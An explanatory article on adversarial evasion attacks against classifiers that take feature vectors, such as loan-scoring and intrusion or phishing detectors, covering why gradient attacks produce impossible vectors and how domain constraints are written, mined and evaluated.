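# Adversarial feature vectors that no valid input produces

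## Why a feature vector can have no real input behind it

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too small to see that make an image classifier mislabel them. But many of the models that someone would gain by fooling score loan applications, detect phishing pages or detect network intrusions. These models take as input a row of numbers that other software has computed from the application, page or traffic.

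A researcher testing such a model can change the numbers in the feature vector directly, without changing the application or page they describe. This is quick and often changes the model's answer. But the new numbers may contradict each other, so that no real application, page or traffic could produce them, or the only real inputs that could produce them may be useless to an attacker. Some of the published evidence on how fragile these models are relies on such vectors.

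### From an object to a decision

A detector might, for example, label network traffic benign or malicious. Its *input object*, the real thing the system receives, is the packets that pass between two machines in, say, one minute. A program counts the connections in these packets, adds up bytes and takes averages. The resulting list of numbers is the *feature vector*, and the procedure that produces it is the *feature map*, written φ. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines φ as a function that takes an object z from the set Z of all objects of its kind and returns a vector x = φ(z) of n real numbers. The model computes a score from x alone, such as the probability that the traffic is malicious, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

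An *evasion attack* changes an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. Typically the attacker has an object that a detector would catch and wants a variant that it will miss. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model.

The attacker controls z, the object from which the system extracts the feature vector. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that attackers normally cannot access the vector a network detector has extracted, yet most research on attacking these detectors changes that vector. Researchers do this mostly for convenience. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) explains that changing real objects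 and checking that they still work takes more computation than changing vectors, and that every kind of object needs its own set of permitted edits.

### What projected gradient descent does to a vector

The standard tool for changing the vector is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack image classifiers and to train sturdier ones. One step reads

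$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)$$

x is the original vector, x^k the version after k steps, y the correct label and θ the model's fixed parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. Its gradient ∇L has one entry per feature, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that feature alone increased. The function sgn keeps only the signs of these entries, so each feature moves by the same small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, or stays where it is if its entry is zero. S is the set of total changes the attack may make, and the projection Π brings the vector back into x + S if a step takes it outside. In the usual version, S lets each feature move at most ε from its original value, so projecting means clipping each feature to that range. The attack repeats the step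 a fixed number of times and succeeds if the model's predicted label has changed.

The gradient depends on how the model combines its features, but the move and the clipping treat each feature separately. If S allows one feature to fall by a lot and another to stay the same, it allows both at once, regardless of what the two features mean. Other versions of PGD limit the overall Euclidean distance instead, but that limit also does not depend on which combinations of values can exist. An attack that changes features without regard to the rules that valid inputs obey is called an *unconstrained attack*.

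Suppose the traffic detector uses three features: the number of connections, the average number of bytes per connection, and the total number of bytes. One malicious record has 10 connections, 500 bytes per connection, and 5,000 bytes in total. Suppose also that near this record the model's score depends only on the total. PGD then lowers only the total, step by step, until the model labels the record benign at 3,000 bytes. The record is now (10, 500, 3,000). But 10 connections that average 500 bytes carry 5,000 bytes in total, so an attacker cannot send any traffic that produces this record.

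An attacker who wants a total of 3,000 has to send less, such as ten connections averaging 300 bytes or six averaging 500. These give the vectors (10, 300, 3,000) and (6, 500, 3,000). Neither is the vector PGD found, and the model may still flag both. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2024 review, describes the same coupling in general terms, where changing the size or frequency of packets also changes the total bytes or the duration.

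Couplings like this come from the way people build features. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) traces them to operators such as Total, Avg and Max, which a feature map applies to the same raw data. Its list of the resulting dependencies includes x_i − x_j/x_k = 0, which is exactly the bytes-per-connection relation. Real traffic records contain many such couplings. For example, *NetDiffuser* (2026) notes that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the gaps between packets all come from the same set of gaps.

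Attacks also drift towards impossible records because training never corrected the model's scores for them. Every training record had a total equal to the product of the other two features, so the model's score for (10, 500, 3,000) went unchecked. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) describe how gradient attacks in general can reach regions with no data, where training has hardly constrained the score. Whether the model errs there is partly luck, but an attack that tries many directions has many chances to find an error.

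### Three ways for a vector to fail

The easiest failure to catch is a value of the wrong type or range. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes a phishing detector with a feature called isMailto, which is 1 if the page's code uses the mailto function and 0 if it does not. An attack that treats the feature as a continuous number may stop at 0.5, a value no page can produce. A feature with several categories can go wrong in more ways, because the feature map usually gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in exactly one of them. The testing tool in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) checks for three faults: an entry other than 0 or 1, several active categories, and no active category. A vector with no active category can be valid if somebody has dropped one category's column from the dataset, but the tool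 still treats it as invalid. Values outside the possible range are even more obvious, such as the patient with negative blood pressure in *Close to Reality* (2026).

In a broken relation, each value is fine by itself and the combination is impossible. The bytes record is one example. Another, from Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, concerns TCP and UDP, two protocols for carrying data across a network. TCP packets have flags, control bits that open and close a connection, and UDP packets have no such thing, so a record of a UDP flow with TCP flags set describes no possible flow. Loans have a less obvious relation. In the lending data that Simonetto and colleagues use, the instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the interest rate R per period and the number of periods T:

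$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the instalment to 300 and leaves the other three numbers unchanged, no lender would calculate that instalment from those terms. A check on each column separately would still accept the altered values.

The hardest failure to catch is a vector that passes every stated rule although no usable object has those features. The three numbers in the earlier vector (10, 300, 3,000) are consistent, and plenty of ordinary traffic could produce them. But if the attacker's malware opens each connection with a 400-byte greeting, it can't average 300 bytes per connection, so this attacker can't produce the vector.

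Malicious PDF files are a real example of this problem. Biggio and colleagues attacked a detector that counts keywords in a file, where each embedded object adds to the counts. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, and a malicious PDF must also keep a working exploit. A vector with lower counts may therefore match many harmless files and still be useless to an attacker who starts with a malicious one. In network traffic, some features can depend on the target machine, such as the number of bytes it sends back, which the attacker cannot set directly.

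### Feasible and realisable

Authors use "feasible" in two senses. Chernikova and Oprea call a vector feasible if some raw data would produce it. Simonetto and colleagues call it feasible if it satisfies a written set of *domain constraints*, rules that the feature vector of every valid input object satisfies. The PDF case shows why these senses need separate words. Here, a vector is *feasible* if it satisfies all the domain constraints that somebody has written down. It is *realisable* if it belongs to an input object that the attacker can make and that still serves the attacker's purpose. Adding a rule can make a feasible vector infeasible, but no change to the rules affects whether a vector is realisable, which depends on the attacker, the starting object and the goal.

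In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), the attack may recompute derived totals after each change, which repairs relations like the one between bytes and connections. But the paper states that it does not guarantee that editing a packet trace could produce every resulting vector.

In symbols, write X for the whole feature space, Ω for the written rules and X_Ω for the vectors that satisfy all of them. Write φ(Z) for the *image* of the feature map, meaning the set of vectors that some object has, and R for the realisable vectors of one particular attacker. Then

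$$R \subseteq \varphi(Z) \subseteq X_\Omega \subseteq X$$

where Z contains valid objects only. PGD searches a box in X. An attack that respects the rules searches X_Ω, and the attacker needs a point in R. The middle inclusion holds as long as every rule in Ω is true; a false rule would throw out real objects. It becomes an equality only if the rules capture the domain completely. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, state this condition: all the vectors in X_Ω can occur in reality when Ω translates the domain's constraints exactly. For three features and one multiplication that may be achievable. For the contents of a program file it is a great deal to ask.

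The image φ(Z) usually fills very little of X. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that in most cases φ is neither one-to-one (injective) nor onto (surjective). It is not onto because some vectors, such as (10, 500, 3,000), come from no object. For a rough count, suppose the number of connections runs from 1 to 100, and the total and the average, both in whole bytes, run up to 100,000. There are then about a trillion possible triples. But the number of connections and the total determine the average, so at most ten million of the triples can come from traffic, or about one in 100,000.

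With continuous features the image is thinner still: a surface in three-dimensional space, with no volume at all. Start at (10, 500, 5,000) and add a to the connections, b to the average and c to the total. The new record is consistent only if

$$c = 500a + 10b + ab$$

and PGD, which settles a, b and c separately, would satisfy this only by accident.

The map is not one-to-one either, because different objects can share a vector. Ten connections of 500 bytes each give the same record as five of 400 and five of 600. This matters to an attacker who has found a promising vector and wants an object to match, since there may be no such object, or there may be many, of which only some still do harm. Biggio and colleagues could go backwards from keyword counts to PDF files with little trouble, and warned that other feature maps are much harder to invert. (The formal conditions under which an attack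 on real objects exists are a subject of their own.)

### Why images hid the problem

In an image file, the pixels are both the raw data and the features, as Chernikova and Oprea note. Any grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255 is a valid image, so φ maps exactly one image to each such grid. The only constraints apply to individual pixels, and an attack can satisfy them at the end by rounding. The method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats each pixel as a continuous number between 0 and 1, solves the attack, then rounds to the nearest of the 256 levels, which slightly reduces the quality of the result. This rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/510 of its range, but rounding a binary feature from 0.5 to either permitted value moves it by half its range, which may well undo the attack.

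PGD's box was a fair description of an attacker who tampers with an image file, and its limit ε served as a proxy for what a human viewer would notice. Sheatsley and colleagues observe that influential papers demonstrated their attacks on images and so assumed an attacker who could change features "arbitrarily and independently". Researchers then applied the methods to other kinds of data and kept the assumption. Even for images, it covers only an attacker who can submit an image file directly. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can change the pixels only through a camera, and has to account for distance, angle and light.

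### Two mistakes in reading the results

It is a mistake to call a model broken because it misclassifies impossible vectors. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees, on records of encrypted network traffic. It classified 99.9% of the unaltered records correctly. Under their strongest attack, accuracy averaged over a range of attack sizes fell to about 44%. However, the attack changed 83 features independently, and the researchers warn that it may produce records no real flow could generate. In real traffic, for example, packet size limits the ratio of bytes to packets.

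Restricting the attacker to real records only removes candidates, so a perfect search among real records would find at most as many successes as a perfect unrestricted search within the same distance. It might find nearly as many or almost none, and the 44% is not enough to tell which. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the examples from standard attacks broke the rules of their domains, and they add that a system that checks for such inputs could simply discard them. Many evaluations do not separate out invalid examples, and Silva and colleagues built their tool partly because existing robustness scores often include them.

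A model can be vulnerable even when one attack against it produces only impossible vectors. Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD against a neural network that screens credit requests and another that detects botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers under common control). PGD fooled the credit model on 22% of the requests and the botnet model on every record, but none of the resulting vectors satisfied the domain constraints. They then ran a search that included the constraints among its objectives from the start, and it found misclassified vectors that satisfied the constraints for 97% of the credit requests and 100% of the botnet records.

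They also attacked random forests, models that combine many decision trees, trained on the same two datasets. The older attack used as the baseline for these models again found no vector that was both feasible and misclassified, while the constraint-aware search succeeded on 42% of the credit requests and 5% of the botnet records. Models on which an attack that ignores the constraints scored zero were thus vulnerable to feasible vectors at rates from 5% to 100%, so a defender can learn almost nothing from that zero about which of these models to worry about.

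## Writing down the rules that valid inputs obey

The search that fooled the credit and botnet models needed a set of domain constraints, and Simonetto and colleagues wrote most of them by hand. Sheatsley and colleagues used an algorithm to mine rules from data instead. Writing rules by hand takes longer, but the person who wrote a rule can explain why it holds, which helps when the rule later rejects a genuine customer.

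### Starting from the feature code

The best source of rules is the program that computes the features, since it determines which vectors can occur. TabularBench is a public benchmark for attacks on tabular models. Its guide to adding data, *Datasets*, has contributors specify each column's type (integer, real number, category or date), its minimum and maximum, and whether the attacker can modify it. The type, minimum and maximum are usually in the code or the file format's specification.

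Where neither gives a limit, one can be taken from the data, but it may exclude valid inputs. For the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues used the smallest and largest values in the training set, so a borrower who earns more than anyone in that set would break the upper bound on income. In a robustness test, this only slightly narrows the range of inputs an attacker can use, but a deployed check with the same bound would reject the borrower. A limit such as a whole-number age from 0 to 120, an example from *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), is easier to defend.

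The next rules are identities. Whenever the code computes one column from others, it creates an equation, so every sum, average, ratio, count and maximum is worth looking for. Total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt, and the columns that together encode one category add up to 1. A minimum and a maximum of the same measurements give an inequality. For example, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, require a patient's highest haemoglobin level to be at least the lowest. The rule has to allow equality because the two values are the same for a patient whose blood the hospital tested only once.

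Other rules come from the domain and appear nowhere in the code. In the botnet data, a packet can hold at most 1,500 bytes. If the features are the total bytes B and the number of packets P, the rule is B ≤ 1500P. This form also works for a record with no packets, where B/P ≤ 1500 would divide by zero. The limit comes from ordinary Ethernet and does not hold on networks set up for larger packets.

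### What this attacker can change

A *mutable feature* is one whose value the attacker can change, so mutability depends on the attacker as well as the feature. Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 loan features as immutable because the lender controls them. That suits an attacker who is a borrower, but not an employee of the lender who can edit the records. Similarly, Dyrmishi and colleagues give blood group as an example of an immutable attribute, but someone with write access to the hospital's database can change a patient's recorded blood group. It is therefore worth keeping a separate list of mutable features for each attacker, apart from the rules that hold for everybody.

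An attacker can change some features in only one direction. In the botnet data, the attacker may add connections but not remove any. This rule excludes changing the earlier record with 10 connections to (6, 500, 3,000), even though those numbers are consistent with each other.

Derived features need a third status besides mutable and immutable. The attacker can't choose their values, but the program recomputes them from the other features. For example, a borrower can't set the instalment directly, but it changes when they ask for a smaller loan. If the rules hold the instalment fixed along with the interest rate and the term, any new loan amount breaks the loan equation, so the rules forbid a change that borrowers make every day. At each step, the attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) recomputes every feature that a rule sets equal to a formula.

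However, the attacker may not know the formula. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *TabularBench* that a credit applicant can alter some of the features, while the lender adds the rest through processing that may be secret. An evaluation that recomputes the added features assumes that the attacker knows how the lender computes them.

### Rules as formulas, and formulas as penalties

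Simonetto and colleagues write the rules in a precise constraint language so that a program can check them. The rules are built from numerical expressions. The simplest expressions are a constant, a feature f_i of the vector under test, and the value x_i that this feature had before the attack. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two expressions gives another expression. A basic rule either compares two expressions, using <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >, or requires a feature to take one of several listed values. Longer rules join shorter ones with "and" or "or". Rules can express mutability by comparing f_i with x_i. An immutable feature satisfies f_i = x_i, and a number of connections that cannot fall satisfies f_i ≥ x_i.

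The language has no "if", but you can write "if a > 0 then b > 0" as "a ≤ 0 or b > 0". It also has no powers, which the loan equation needs. The loans in this dataset run for either 36 or 60 months, so you could write out the multiplications for each case, but it is easier to add a power operator, which the TabularBench software allows.

Simonetto and colleagues then translate each rule into a *penalty*, a number that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it fails:

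| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of b₁, …, b_k | the absolute difference between a and the nearest b |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of the two penalties |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of the two penalties |

Swapping the sides of ≤ and < gives ≥ and >, and a ≠ b means "a < b or b < a". A rule set's penalty is the sum of its rules' penalties, so it is zero exactly when the vector is feasible. Later work, including *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), has kept this translation. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses the more general form g(x) ≤ b, which also covers these rules if g is the penalty and b is zero. An attack can use the penalties to steer towards feasible vectors, while a check only has to test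 whether they are zero.

The way a rule is written affects the steering. For the impossible traffic record (10, 500, 3,000) from earlier, the rule "total = connections × average" gives a penalty of |3,000 − 5,000| = 2,000, while "average = total ÷ connections" gives |500 − 300| = 200. Both versions accept the same records, but in a sum over many rules, the first counts ten times as much for this record.

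Violating a strict inequality on a count can add almost nothing to the sum. One rule for web addresses requires that an address containing "http" also contain a slash. It can be written as "a ≤ 0 or b > 0", where a is the number of times "http" occurs and b is the number of slashes. A record with a = 1 and b = 0 breaks the rule, but its penalty is only min(1, τ) = τ, because any b above zero, however small, would satisfy it. A checker that ignores penalties below 0.01 would accept the record. Since slashes come in whole numbers, b > 0 can be replaced with b ≥ 1, which raises the penalty to 1.

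### The loan equation and its tolerance

The loan equation from the previous section, I = L·R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1), gives an instalment of 332.14 for L = 10,000, R = 0.01 a month and T = 36. An attack that lowers the instalment to 300 without changing L, R or T gets a penalty of 32.14.

This is the size of the contradiction, which is different from the change the attacker would have to make. To get an instalment of 300 at the same rate and term, a borrower has to ask for a loan of about 9,032, which is 968 less. The model's input then has both a lower instalment and a smaller loan, so its output may differ from the one it gave when only the instalment was lower.

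The equation also needs a special case for interest-free loans, where R = 0 and the fraction becomes 0/0, although the instalment is L/T. The TabularBench software has a division operator that returns a fallback value when the denominator is zero, but whoever writes the rule still has to supply the correct value.

A check for exact equality will reject nearly every genuine loan, because lenders round amounts. Mambu's documentation for its banking software, *Payment methods for DBEI loans*, attributes small deviations in the last instalment to currency rounding and gives a schedule in which that instalment is one cent lower than the others. Rounding to the cent changes an instalment by at most half a cent, so a tolerance of one cent may seem generous.

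But the recorded interest rate is rounded too. Suppose the file gives the yearly rate to hundredths of a percentage point. The true rate may then differ from the recorded one by up to 0.005 percentage points a year, or about 0.0000042 a month as a fraction. To see what this does to the instalment, differentiate the equation with respect to R:

$$\frac{dI}{dR} = L\left[\frac{1}{1-v^{T}} - \frac{R\,T\,v^{T+1}}{(1-v^{T})^2}\right], \qquad v = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

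For the example loan, this is about 5,731, and multiplying it by 0.0000042 gives 2.4 cents. A loan recorded at 12.00% a year may have an actual rate of 12.005% and an instalment of 332.17, while the check calculates 332.14. A one-cent tolerance would reject this valid loan. Rounding the instalment can add another half a cent, bringing the gap to as much as 2.9 cents, so this loan needs a tolerance of about three cents.

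Other loans need a larger tolerance. The effect of rounding the rate is proportional to the loan amount, and for a loan of 40,000 over 60 months at the same rate it is about ten cents. If the feature code stored the *monthly* rate to hundredths of a percentage point, the error in the rate would be twelve times as large and the example instalment could be off by 29 cents. A check can set the tolerance for each loan by calculating the instalment at the lowest and highest rates that round to the recorded one, widening that range by half a cent at each end, and accepting anything within it. An attacker could then change the instalment by a few cents, which hardly helps someone who needs to lower it by 32 dollars.

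A tolerance also has to fit the units of its rule. Three cents is strict for an instalment, but 0.03 on a rule about monthly interest rates, which are around 0.01, would let almost any violation pass. The same problem arises if the check runs on features rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as models often require. If instalments go up to 1,500 dollars, a tolerance of 0.01 on the rescaled feature allows an error of 15 dollars.

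### How many rules four datasets needed

Simonetto and colleagues wrote rules for four datasets: loans, botnet traffic, Windows program files (some of them malware) and web addresses (some of them phishing).

| Dataset | Features | Immutable features | Relations between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 47 | 19 | 10 (3 linear, 7 non-linear) |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 324 | 360 (326 linear, 34 non-linear) |
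| Program files | 24,222 | 88 | 7 (4 linear, 3 non-linear) |
| Web addresses | 63 | – | 14 (7 linear, 7 of the form "if a > 0 then b > 0") |

The loans also have 94 bounds, a minimum and a maximum for each of the 47 columns. The 360 relations for botnet traffic are probably less work to write than they look, because the features describe packets, bytes and durations separately for each of a list of network ports. One rule can therefore serve as a template for many ports.

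For the program files, Simonetto and colleagues took the immutable features from Microsoft's description of the file format. They found the relations partly by examining real files and variants made by AIMED, a tool that mutates malware. Seven relations are very few for 24,222 features, even though the TabularBench paper reports that each one involves most of the features. A vector could satisfy all seven and still be far from any working program.

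The number of rules also depends on the language they are written in. Stoian and colleagues allow only linear inequalities, and have four rules for the loan data and eight for the web addresses. The loan equation can't be one of the four because it multiplies and divides features by each other. The TabularBench paper gives the same loan data 28 features and 9 relations in one place, and 47 features and 10 relations in another. A list of rules is therefore useful only with the exact version of the feature code it describes.

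### Running the rules on clean data

Every valid object satisfies every true rule, so if a record of unattacked data fails a rule, either the rule or the record is wrong. To find out which, one can run every rule on every record and count the failures per rule. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes two figures for synthetic data that are also useful here: the share of records that break at least one rule, and the share of rules that at least one record breaks. Both should be zero on clean data.

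A rule that fails on a large share of the records is almost certainly wrong. For example, Simonetto and colleagues mention a rule that the total credit amount must equal the monthly payment times the number of months. This is true if the total includes interest. If "total credit amount" were taken to mean L, the rule would reject every loan that bears interest, including the example loan, whose 36 instalments add up to about 11,957.

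If only a few records fail a rule, it is worth extracting their features again from the original objects. Some records will turn out to be corrupt and can be deleted. Others will come from valid objects, and fail because of a bug in the feature code or because a missing value was filled in with the column's average. Deleting these won't solve the problem, because valid inputs will keep producing such vectors as long as the deployed system runs the same code. The rule has to allow them unless someone fixes the code.

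This test cannot catch every mistake. In an unattacked record every feature equals its original value, so a mutability rule such as f_i = x_i always passes, even if it is wrong about what the attacker can change. Bounds taken from the smallest and largest values in a dataset will also pass on that dataset, so they need to be tested on records that were not used to set them.

Clean data can't show that the rules are too loose, either, because genuine records would still pass if a rule such as the loan equation were missing. In their 2022 paper, Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that three published attacks that restrict only individual features and ignore the relations between them run a high risk of producing totally unrealistic examples. One way to look for such gaps is to take a clean record, make one derived feature incorrect, and check whether the record now breaks any rule.

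Testing rules against genuine records exposes a rule that is too tight only if the data include a genuine record that breaks it. For example, one rule for program files compares the number of imported functions that have their own column with the total number of imports. Simonetto and colleagues describe the first number as "less than" the second. Taken literally, that would reject a file whose imports all have their own columns, so "at most" would be safer. If the collection contains no such file, both versions pass the test.

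Other rules hold only for one sample. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) uses the rule that a house in zip code 98004 or 98005 costs more than 400,000 dollars. That may describe one set of sales well, but a cheap sale between relatives or a large enough fall in prices would break it. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) learns its rules from training data and acknowledges that they may exclude combinations that the domain allows but the data don't contain.

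Finally, correct rules go out of date. The loan data allow terms of 36 or 60 months, and the TabularBench documentation shows how to replace that rule with one that also allows 48. If a lender started offering 48-month loans without making this change, its check would reject all of them. The feature code can change too. If a new version removes the leading "https://" from web addresses before counting, an address whose host name begins with "http" may contain "http" but no slash. An old rule that requires a slash whenever "http" appears would then reject a legitimate page. Rerunning the rules on new clean data after every code change will catch both problems, provided the data include such loans and addresses. It will not reveal that a new column has no rules.

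## Learning the rules from data and testing them

Sometimes nobody can list the rules, for example because the feature code belongs to a supplier or the dataset comes with only column names. A program can still search the genuine records for combinations of values that never occur. Each rule found this way is a guess, because a missing combination may be impossible or just rare.

### Valiant's algorithm

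Sheatsley and colleagues learned their rules with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It needs only valid records, which helps because datasets rarely include impossible ones. Each rule is a *clause*, a list of conditions joined by "or". The algorithm starts with every possible clause, goes through the records one at a time, and deletes each clause that a record violates.

Suppose there are two binary features, a and b, and the data consist of the records (0, 0) and (1, 1). There are four possible clauses, and each forbids one record:

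| Clause | Record it forbids | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 or b = 1 | (0, 0) | the first record deletes it |
| a = 1 or b = 0 | (0, 1) | it survives |
| a = 0 or b = 1 | (1, 0) | it survives |
| a = 0 or b = 0 | (1, 1) | the second record deletes it |

The two surviving clauses together mean that a equals b. A later record (0, 1) would delete the second clause and leave only "a = 0 or b = 1", which means that b is 1 whenever a is. This happens even if the record is corrupt, so one bad record can delete a true rule.

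Features with more than two values make the algorithm harder to set up. Sheatsley and colleagues give an example with three network services. SSH runs only over TCP, NTP runs only over UDP, and DNS runs over both. The rule about SSH is "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", and its second condition lists two values. Let k be the largest number of values that one condition may list. With k = 1, six clauses are possible, such as "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS". Each forbids two combinations of protocol and service, at least one of which occurs in real traffic, so the algorithm deletes all six and learns nothing about SSH.

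A large k has the opposite problem. In another example, two features with four values each give 16 possible records, and the data contain four of them. The learned rules accept seven records with k = 1, five with k = 2, and only the four in the data with k = 3. The algorithm has then memorised the data, and an attacker would have to submit an exact copy of a known record.

Sheatsley and colleagues chose k = 1 to measure how well the rules protect a model in the worst case. They prove that a larger k never accepts a vector that a smaller k rejects, so k = 1 leaves the attacker the most freedom.

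Setting k = 1 also takes much less computation. The number of starting clauses is then the product of the numbers of values each feature can take. Ten features with six values each give about 60 million clauses, but allowing conditions of every length would give about 8 × 10¹⁷. Even with k = 1, the researchers first cut their phishing data from 48 features to 10 and their network data from 41 to 11, which lowered the network model's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

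These cuts left roughly 10,000 starting clauses for the network data and 8,400 for the phishing data. The algorithm kept 5,330 of the network clauses, taking 180 seconds, and 1,995 of the phishing clauses, taking 7 seconds. A third dataset, with 2.5 million traffic records, took 76 minutes. The time grows in proportion to the number of records but exponentially with the number of features. Continuous features also have to be sorted into ranges beforehand, and the clustering method used for this could take days on the full data.

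To test how well the rules hold for new data, the researchers relearned them from only the training records. These rules rejected 1.7% of the network test records and 0.45% of the phishing test records.

### Denial constraints

Ben-Tov and colleagues mine a different kind of rule, the *denial constraint*, for CaFA, their attack on tabular models. A denial constraint is a set of conditions that must not all hold for the same pair of records. Database researchers developed these constraints to find errors in tables. In *EviDC*, Zhou, Han and Wan (2026) use a table of five employees in which nobody hired before a colleague has a lower level than that colleague. A program would mine this as a constraint, but the company could break it by hiring an experienced manager.

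The traffic records from earlier obey a denial constraint that is always true. If one record has c connections, an average of m bytes and a total of t, and another has c′, m′ and t′, then

$$\text{not}\,\left(c \ge c' \ \text{and}\ m \ge m' \ \text{and}\ t < t'\right)$$

If one record has at least as many connections as another and at least as high an average, its total can't be smaller. The impossible record (10, 500, 3,000) breaks this rule when compared with the genuine record (8, 450, 3,600). If the attack had lowered the total only to 4,000, the record would have passed this comparison but failed one with (10, 480, 4,800).

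Which errors a denial constraint catches depends on the genuine records used for comparison. CaFA compares the vector under test with records from the training data and counts each pairing of a constraint with a training record as a separate rule. The conditions compare each feature only with the same feature in the other record and include no arithmetic, so the rules can only approximate an equation such as "total = connections × average". More comparison records improve the approximation, but the rules can still miss small errors.

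CaFA mines these constraints "softly", allowing up to 1% of the training samples to violate each one. A true rule can therefore survive a few malformed records that would have eliminated it in Valiant's algorithm, but a false rule with rare exceptions survives too. The exceptions can also add up across rules. If 100 rules each rejected a different 1% of the genuine records, no record would pass all of them.

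CaFA uses only some of the constraints it mines. It ranks them by how short they are, how well the data support them and how often records violate them. Ben-Tov and colleagues set the weights of these criteria after inspecting the resulting rankings by hand. For each chosen constraint, CaFA picks the training records that lead to the fewest violations.

### Measuring what a rule set misses

A constraint set is *sound* if it rejects every vector that no valid input produces, and *complete* if it accepts the vector of every valid input. In the notation of the first section, soundness means that X_Ω ⊆ φ(Z), and completeness means that φ(Z) ⊆ X_Ω. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a set that rejects everything is sound and a set with no rules is complete. Mined rules can be both unsound and incomplete.

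Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate the completeness and soundness of a mined rule set, because exact values would require a list of all valid vectors. They estimate completeness as the share of genuine test records that satisfy every rule in the set. To estimate soundness, they need records that are known to be invalid, which they make using *golden constraints*, hand-written rules that mining should have found.

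The test starts with a genuine record that passes the mined rules, and changes it to break one golden constraint, using a random value that is certain to break it. For example, it might take a bank client whom the bank had never contacted before and record that the previous marketing campaign succeeded with this client. If the mined set now rejects the record, it has caught the violation. Soundness is the share of such violations that the set catches, over all the records and golden constraints. The F1 score combines the two measures:

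$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{completeness} \cdot \text{soundness}}{\text{completeness} + \text{soundness}}$$

This measure is close to the lower of the two values when they are far apart, so a set of rules can't score high by accepting or rejecting everything.

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the test on 1,500 records from a bank's marketing data, which a model uses to predict whether a client will buy a product:

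| Mined set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, k = 1 | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 25.2% |

The 51,000 clauses from Valiant's algorithm missed 92% of the violations, and 100 denial constraints missed about as many. One reason is that clauses learned with k = 1 can't express rules like the one about SSH. Another is that the researchers divided each continuous feature into only four ranges, so a change within a range can't violate any clause.

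The set of 3.5 million rules pairs each of 7,000 denial constraints with 500 training records. It caught every violation, but it also rejected 86% of the genuine records. Its perfect soundness was measured on the roughly 216 records that it accepted before the test changed them. The test doesn't show whether the set would have accepted a harmless change to these records, and a set this strict may reject almost any change.

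The best balance depends on what the rules are for. An evaluation with rules that are too loose counts impossible vectors as successful attacks and makes the model look weaker than it is, while one with rules that are too strict misses attacks that would work. On the bank data, CaFA's feasible success rate was about 78% with a constraint set whose F1 score was 13%, and about 30% with a set whose F1 score was 80%. Most inputs to a deployed check are genuine, and even the 5,000 constraints with the best F1 score would raise a false alarm for nearly 12% of the genuine ones. F1 gives both errors equal weight, which doesn't suit either use particularly well.

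### How good the golden constraints are

The soundness figures are only as reliable as the golden constraints they are based on, and the bank data has just four. Two of these concern clients the bank had not contacted before. The first requires the outcome of the previous campaign to be "unknown" if there was no earlier contact. The second requires both this and the reverse, so it already includes the first. Both follow from how the bank keeps its records.

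The other two golden constraints are much weaker. One requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old, and the other requires every administrative employee to have a secondary education. Nearly all the records comply, but nothing prevents a student from marrying or an administrative employee from getting a degree, and 0.2% of the clients in the data break the rule about students. Half of the golden constraints therefore give a mined set credit for soundness when it rejects clients who are unusual but possible, such as a married student.

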